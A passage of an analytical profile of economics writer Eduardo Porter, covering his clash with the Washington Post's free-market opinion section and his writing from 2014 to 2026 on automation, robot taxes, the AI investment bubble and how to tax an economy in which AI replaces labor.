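Porter had never claimed to be neutral, and Lewis could almost have quoted him in defense of the new policy. But Porter had read the science before he ruled out climate change deniers, whereas Bezos excluded a whole class of arguments in advance. Under Bezos's rule, a columnist who concluded from the evidence on for-profit hospitals that profit was doing harm, as Porter had in 2013, would have had to publish elsewhere. Porter could probably still have published his immigration column, because letting employers hire the workers they need is a free-market idea.

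### Checking the predictions

Porter's email predicted that the section would side with technology owners on policy and publish little about the harm markets and technology do. Anyone with access to the Post's archive could check both predictions. A fair test of the second would compare how many editorials and columns were mainly about such harm in a year before the change and in a year after it. His warning about "tight constraints on thought" is harder to test because it concerns columns that writers never propose or editors turn down. Marcus's column, four months before the email, was one known case.

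Individual pieces are weaker evidence, and they conflict. In *Fare thee well, Adam O'Neal*, a harsh review of O'Neal's year, former Post media columnist Margaret Sullivan singled out a late-2025 editorial titled "In defense of the White House ballroom", which supported Trump after he tore down part of the building. That editorial fits Porter's later claim about pleasing Trump. But also in late 2025, the editorial board argued that the factory jobs Trump and other politicians were promising would not return, according to AlterNet's *Trump is pointlessly trying to resurrect jobs that 'aren't coming back'*. A section that existed to please Trump would not have published that argument, which isn't very optimistic either.

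Porter takes much the same view of factory jobs. In a column on Trump's tariffs, he attributed Washington's campaigns to restore manufacturing largely to "misplaced nostalgia", according to AlterNet's *Trump's 'stupid' obsession with manufacturing makes no sense*. About 91 percent of respondents to a survey by the National Association of Manufacturers, an industry lobby, said they used imported components. Tariffs make those components more expensive and the firms less competitive. Porter called Joe Biden's strategy "not quite as stupid" but ineffectual, AlterNet reported, because manufacturing output was roughly the same as twenty years earlier. He made an exception for advanced semiconductors and technologies that reduce carbon emissions, which he thought the government had good reason to support.

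The survey figure counts firms that use any imported parts at all, so it shows how many firms the tariffs affect but not how badly those firms are hurt. Flat output is also a harsh test of Biden's policy, since a chip plant takes years to build. Still, Porter and the section he had left agreed that the jobs were gone, though they would probably disagree about what to do next. Porter favored policies that raise low wages in services because service workers earn less on average than factory workers. Some of those policies, such as a higher minimum wage, would be hard to defend in a section devoted to free markets.

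The factory editorial does not settle Porter's two predictions, because a free-market opinion section would oppose tariffs anyway. But it does count against his later, simpler explanation that Bezos remade the paper to please Trump.

### O'Neal's account

O'Neal described the change as an attempt to reach more people. He told the libertarian magazine Reason in 2025 that having an audience of very similar people was not "a great business model", as quoted in Mediaite's *Washington Post Opinion Editor Resigns After One Year*. He wanted to keep existing subscribers while winning over people like his father, who would never have trusted the Post enough to subscribe.

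On July 31, 2026, about a year after he started, O'Neal told the staff that he would leave at the end of August. He was "very proud of everything we've accomplished together", according to Katz (2026), in *Washington Post Opinion Editor Adam O'Neal to Step Down After One Year*. He wrote that the section had embraced its mission of "championing free markets and personal liberties" and was now on "a sustainable footing", and he pointed to gains in audience. Jeff D'Onofrio, by then the publisher, said the section had become more balanced and more financially sustainable.

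Sullivan wrote that O'Neal was leaving for an undisclosed personal reason, though some insiders speculated that the paper had fired him. Status, a media newsletter, reported in early September that he had left quietly. Sullivan also noted that the Post had been losing large sums and had laid off almost half its newsroom in February 2026. O'Neal was speaking only about the opinion section, so both accounts could be true.

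Even if the section gained readers, that would not rebut Porter's criticism, because a newspaper can win subscribers by promoting a doctrine, as the Journal's opinion pages have for decades. D'Onofrio's claim about balance is more relevant to the dispute. Bringing conservative arguments to a paper with mostly left-leaning readers may well have widened what those readers saw. But the section also turned away opponents of its two pillars, and O'Neal himself described its mission as "championing". O'Neal and Porter described the section in similar terms but disagreed about whether a newspaper should have one like it.

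### The Guardian and *Being There*

Porter says The Guardian has given him "enormous freedom" in his column. He started his newsletter, *Being There*, around the beginning of 2026. He named it after Jerzy Kosinski's novel and the Peter Sellers film, in which powerful people mistake a gardener for a great mind. Porter likes the story as a satire of a ruling class that believes what suits it, and adds that everyone has the same bias.

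He says he wants to work out how so many Americans came to hold a worldview "so unremittingly hostile to others", and what might lead to a less belligerent world. He is returning to the subject of *American Poison*, now with democracy at stake and, as he puts it, "free of institutional constraints". He promised a few essays a week and has kept to it. Reletter, a newsletter directory, counted 108 issues in roughly the first six months. The essays were free, though he hoped eventually to make a living from them.

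In mid-2026 Porter wrote about the Supreme Court and birthright citizenship, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and the limits of Trump's power. His essay on falling birth rates annoyed some readers because he argued that innovation was the best hope for dealing with environmental problems, and he wrote a follow-up to answer them. Although he had complained that the Post would ignore the downsides of technology, he evidently does not oppose technology itself.

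Porter also has a profile on the Georgetown Americas Institute's website, according to which he divides his time between Mexico City and Brooklyn. It gives him no title, so it isn't evidence that he holds a post there. EconoFact, which publishes short explanations of economic policy, lists him as a board member. Its entry still has him working at The Washington Post, so the board listing may be out of date too.

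## Automation and AI in Porter's writing, 2014 to 2026

Porter was already writing about machines and jobs in 2014. Most economists then thought that new technology could not leave workers as a whole worse off, though he suspected it could. In his Economic Scene column he mostly reported other people's worries, but by 2019 he was discussing taxes on robots, and in 2026 he asked who would feed people whose work nobody needed.

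### Workers and horses

Porter opens *Tech Leaps, Job Losses and Rising Inequality* (2014) with new medical tools, including one that could predict postpartum depression from a pregnant woman's posts on Twitter. He then asks whether technology has become a substitute for labor that lets employers do without workers. Economists had long thought of capital as a complement to labor that makes workers more valuable to employers. Robert Solow, who won the Nobel for his work on growth, had proposed that workers and owners would each keep a roughly stable share of income.

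Labor's share of American income had been falling for almost half a century, and corporate profits were at their highest share of income since records began in the 1920s. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman of the University of Chicago had found the same decline in labor's share around the world, as equipment became cheaper relative to labor. Education offered little protection. Three Canadian economists found that American demand for highly skilled workers had peaked around 2000, after which graduates took lesser jobs and pushed less-educated people further down. Porter called this "capital-biased technical change", meaning technology that favors owners over workers regardless of skill.

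Solow told Porter that technology was probably only one cause, along with weaker unions and a lower minimum wage, and that "We will know better in 10 or 15 years." Porter proposed no remedy and concluded that the only safe course seemed to be to have a lot of money already. He also warned that health care jobs might not stay safe, but five years later he reported from Phoenix that health care was one of the industries adding the most jobs.

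Porter takes the comparison with horses from Wassily Leontief, an economist who had argued in the early 1980s that machines could replace people as they had replaced draft animals. In *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), Porter explains that smaller oat rations might have delayed the horses' replacement by tractors, but not for long. Accepting less pay would likewise not save a worker's job if a machine could do it for less than the worker needs to live on. Leontief joked that horses with the vote might have got "the necessary appropriation from Congress".

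Porter relied mainly on Lawrence Summers, the former Treasury secretary. Summers recalled that when he was a student in the 1970s, the "smart people" believed higher productivity would give people more to spend and so create new jobs, and only "stupid people" worried about technological unemployment. He later thought that if the "stupid people" were right, the world would look quite like the present. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who were not working rose from one in 20 in the 1960s to three in 20 by 2016.

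That is a large change, but it took fifty years, most of them before machine learning had practical uses, and Solow's other causes could explain part of it. Forecasts also varied widely. One put half of American jobs at risk, while a paper from the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development found that only 9 percent of workers faced a high risk, because even vulnerable occupations include tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with customers in person.

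A week earlier Porter had argued against a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, while there was still plenty of work. He wrote that it would require either dismantling the existing safety net or raising taxes to Scandinavian levels. He was more open to it in a world of robots. Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University was modeling an economy in which robots both raise output and make workers poorer, and Porter suggested that a heavy estate tax could then pay for a universal income. These positions are consistent, because the usual objection to paying people who don't work is that fewer of them will work, and that matters much less if employers have no use for them.

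### Phoenix and the robot tax

By 2019 Porter was a reporter again. In *Tech Is Splitting the U.S. Work Force in Two* (2019), which WRAL republished, he argued more specifically that automation was moving workers without degrees into badly paid services rather than out of work. Phoenix had many technology companies, but its semiconductor industry, which paid an average of $2,790 a week, employed 16,600 people, about 10,000 fewer than three decades earlier. Restaurants there employed 136,000 people at less than $450 a week.

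Porter reported that the 58 least productive industries in Phoenix had added ten times as many jobs since 2010 as the 58 most productive, partly because the low-productivity group was already much larger. His numbers imply that employment grew about 26 percent in the least productive industries and 9 percent in the most productive.

For national evidence, Porter cited David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Anna Salomons of Utrecht University, who he said had found that over forty years jobs fell in every industry that adopted technology to raise productivity, while other industries made up the loss. He contrasted this with the move from farms to factories, when displaced workers found more productive jobs. The British economist Adair Turner compared the present to an economy in which farmers with new tractors had spent their extra income on servants. Not all of Porter's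 local figures fit this pattern, since employment in computer systems design in Phoenix rose from 7,000 to 11,000 in seven years.

Porter offered a remedy the same month in *Don't Fight the Robots. Tax Them*, a Times analysis that Pulse Uganda republished. He argued first that governments would need the money. Income taxes supplied half of the $3 trillion the Internal Revenue Service collected each year and payroll taxes another third, so replacing workers with robots would shrink revenue just as more people needed help.

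Second, he argued that the tax system subsidized automation even when machines were no better than workers. Employers owe payroll tax on a worker but not on a robot. Many could also use accelerated depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit faster than the equipment wears out. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who appears in most of Porter's work on automation, and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University argued that such subsidies lead companies to replace workers even when doing so saves society nothing.

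The payroll tax is good evidence for this, but depreciation is more complicated. A company that pays someone $50,000 a year for ten years deducts the wages as it pays them. If it buys a $500,000 robot and deducts the full price immediately, the two get equal treatment, because each expense is deducted when the money is spent. The robot has an advantage if the company borrows to buy it and deducts the interest too. Porter's claim that removing the tax break "would not hurt economic growth" therefore depends on how companies pay for their machines.

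Summers had opposed taxing robots in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (2017). He accepted that displaced workers were a serious problem but saw no reason to single out robots, and he asked about the kiosks that print boarding passes. Porter agreed that defining a robot would be difficult. He listed several possible taxes, including one that would make companies cover the payroll taxes of the workers they replaced, but he also mentioned cutting subsidies for all capital investment and lowering taxes on labor. The last two avoid Summers's objection because they don't require anyone to decide whether a kiosk is a robot.

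### Helping workers instead of replacing them

Porter was more hopeful in a Washington Post column, *AI doesn’t have to destroy jobs. It can empower the working class* (2024). He argued that earlier computers mostly helped people who already had expertise, such as doctors and lawyers. AI could supply some of that expertise, so that a nurse or medical technician might diagnose patients and prescribe treatment. Porter cited research in which an AI assistant helped customer support agents resolve more cases an hour, with the largest gains among novices. In another experiment, programmers using an AI tool finished their tasks 56 percent faster.

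This time the remedy was to steer the technology toward helping workers, which Porter said would require policymakers and companies to change their approach. He quoted Acemoglu, Autor and their colleague Simon Johnson as saying this was unlikely given how companies were investing.

Technology that helps workers do more can still reduce how many are needed. If each customer service agent handles 15 percent more cases and the total number of cases stays the same, the employer needs 13 percent fewer agents. Porter described a similar case in November 2024, in EconoFact's *Winners and Losers from Technological Change*. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in each bank branch, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them, so the total number of tellers barely changed. By then, government forecasters expected that number to fall sharply.

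Porter also told EconoFact that he found automated phone menus "terribly frustrating" and doubted that they had helped customers. In the research he had cited in March, an AI assistant did raise customer satisfaction, but it worked alongside a human agent.

By then he was less hopeful about skilled work too. He said that automation had mostly spared people who solve complex problems for a living, but that AI now threatened paralegals and artists as well, although "the jury is still out".

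### The bubble

Porter wrote two columns about the AI investment bubble for The Guardian in late 2025. In the first, *Once the AI bubble pops, we’ll all suffer* (October 23), he wrote that the world economy now depended on whether AI succeeded and that "we are probably doomed either way". American hiring had stalled, more borrowers were falling behind on loans, and Donald Trump's tariffs and immigration policy were making things worse. The headline included the question of whether a crash might be better than letting the bubble grow. According to the subheading, a recession was coming, but there was hope of building "something more promising from the pieces".

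Many people then believed that only AI investment kept the American economy growing. They based this on a figure from Jason Furman, formerly Barack Obama's chief economist, showing that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for over 90 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. Slow Boring's *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy* reported the figure but warned that growth would not have been zero without the data centers, since much of the money and labor that went into them could have gone elsewhere.

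Imports are another reason the 90 percent figure exaggerates how much growth the country would have lost if companies had built no data centers. Suppose a company spends $100 on a data center, including $70 on foreign chips. Investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $70 of imports, so GDP rises by only $30.

A crash could still do more harm than the boom did good if lenders and shareholders lost enough money. Porter also listed weaknesses unrelated to AI that gave him reason to expect trouble.

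### Taxing an economy without wages

In 2019 Porter wrote that an economy in which robots did all the work "may be a Silicon Valley pipe dream". In early 2026 he took that economy as the premise of another Guardian column, *If AI makes human labor obsolete, who decides who gets to eat?*, about how people "who do not have an equity stake in the AI revolution" would live if nobody paid them to work.

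AI had not made labor obsolete in the United States by May 2026. Employers added 172,000 jobs that month and unemployment was 4.3 percent, according to The AI/Labor Report, a daily newsletter and podcast, although it also reported 38,000 job losses in tech. The writer Cal Newport noted in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* that some leaders of AI companies had begun to retreat from their talk of automating jobs. This doesn't refute Porter, who was asking what would happen if AI did make labor obsolete, but it does mean there may be time to prepare.

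Porter took his tax plan from *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), a Brookings Institution working paper by the University of Virginia economists Korinek and Lockwood. They note that governments rely heavily on taxing wages. If wages are 60 percent of output, a 40 percent tax on them raises 24 percent of output. If wages fall to 10 percent of output, even a 100 percent tax would raise only 10 percent, and hardly anyone would work if the government took all their wages.

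In the first stage of their plan, while people still do most of the consuming, governments would switch to taxing consumption. People can only spend what they earn or already own, so a constant tax on spending works like a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. It also doesn't reduce the return on saving. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. Invested for a year at 5 percent, it grows to $105, which buys $84 worth, still 5 percent more. A tax on the investment return would reduce that 5 percent and discourage people from investing.

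*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that a consumption tax by itself is regressive, because poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do. Korinek and Lockwood deal with this by giving everyone the same payment out of the revenue. If the tax takes a fifth of all spending and the payment is $10,000, someone who spends $20,000 gains $6,000 and someone who spends $200,000 loses $30,000.

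The second stage begins if AI systems absorb a growing share of resources, for example by using the income they produce to build more computers. A consumption tax would miss those computers because nobody consumes them, so governments would have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting this tax to deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year. Taking more now gives people more to live on but leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent.

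In his column, Porter puts American taxes at about 26 percent of GDP and taxes on capital at about 2 percent, so capital taxes would have to raise 13 times as much to replace all the others. The tax rate on capital would have to rise by less than that, because there would be far more capital income to tax. If owners now receive 40 percent of GDP, capital taxes of 2 percent of GDP amount to an average rate of 5 percent on that income. If owners received all of GDP, a rate of 26 percent would be enough, which is about five times the current rate and no more than the economy as a whole already pays.

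Relying on consumption taxes would be hard in a different way. If households kept spending about two-thirds of GDP, raising the full 26 percent of GDP from them would take about 39 percent of their spending, equivalent to adding 64 percent to pre-tax prices. Much of that money would return to households as payments, but any government proposing the tax would first have to explain the higher prices.

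The plan also conflicts with some of what Porter suggested in 2019. Korinek and Lockwood would delay taxes on robots and computing equipment until the second stage, because taxing them earlier would discourage useful investment. They would allow a tax on a household's use of a chatbot, since that is consumption. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis, according to the Brookings page for *Public finance in the age of AI*.

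### Who decides

Porter doubted that good tax design would be enough, because workers whom nobody needs may also lose their political power. Leontief had joked that people's advantage over horses was the vote. Porter now feared that the vote might give people little power once they could no longer threaten to stop working.

Retired people are a partial counterexample to Porter's claim. They do no paid work, yet American politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. But they earned those pensions, and they live among workers who expect to retire too. Porter's own example of the cotton gin complicates his claim more. He told EconoFact that the machine made owners rich and raised the demand for enslaved workers, whose conditions probably got harsher. Plantation owners badly needed these workers, but the workers gained no power from this because they had no right to vote or leave. Economic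 usefulness gives people power when they are free to withhold their work, so Porter's fear makes most sense for countries where workers have that freedom and would lose the benefit of it.

AI alignment usually means making a system act as its developers or users intend. Porter concluded that it must also bind the owners of AI to society's goals, because a system could do exactly what its owner wanted and still leave everyone else with nothing. This continues the warning about technology owners in his resignation email. He had already told EconoFact that which technologies companies deploy "depends on who has power to make the decisions".

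Constraining AI's owners would depend more on tax and ownership laws than on how engineers train AI. Those laws would achieve little if the owners could not control their own systems, so the technical problem would remain. Society would also have to agree on its goals. In *American Poison*, Porter had described voters who gave up public services rather than share them, and such voters might also let AI's owners keep the money.

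Porter also mentioned public shares in AI companies as a possibility. Korinek and Lockwood would introduce them before either stage of taxation, as a form of insurance. A government could, for example, set up a fund that invests in AI companies and distributes the returns. That order suits Porter's argument, because if workers are going to lose their influence along with their jobs, they would do better to get the shares while employers still need them.
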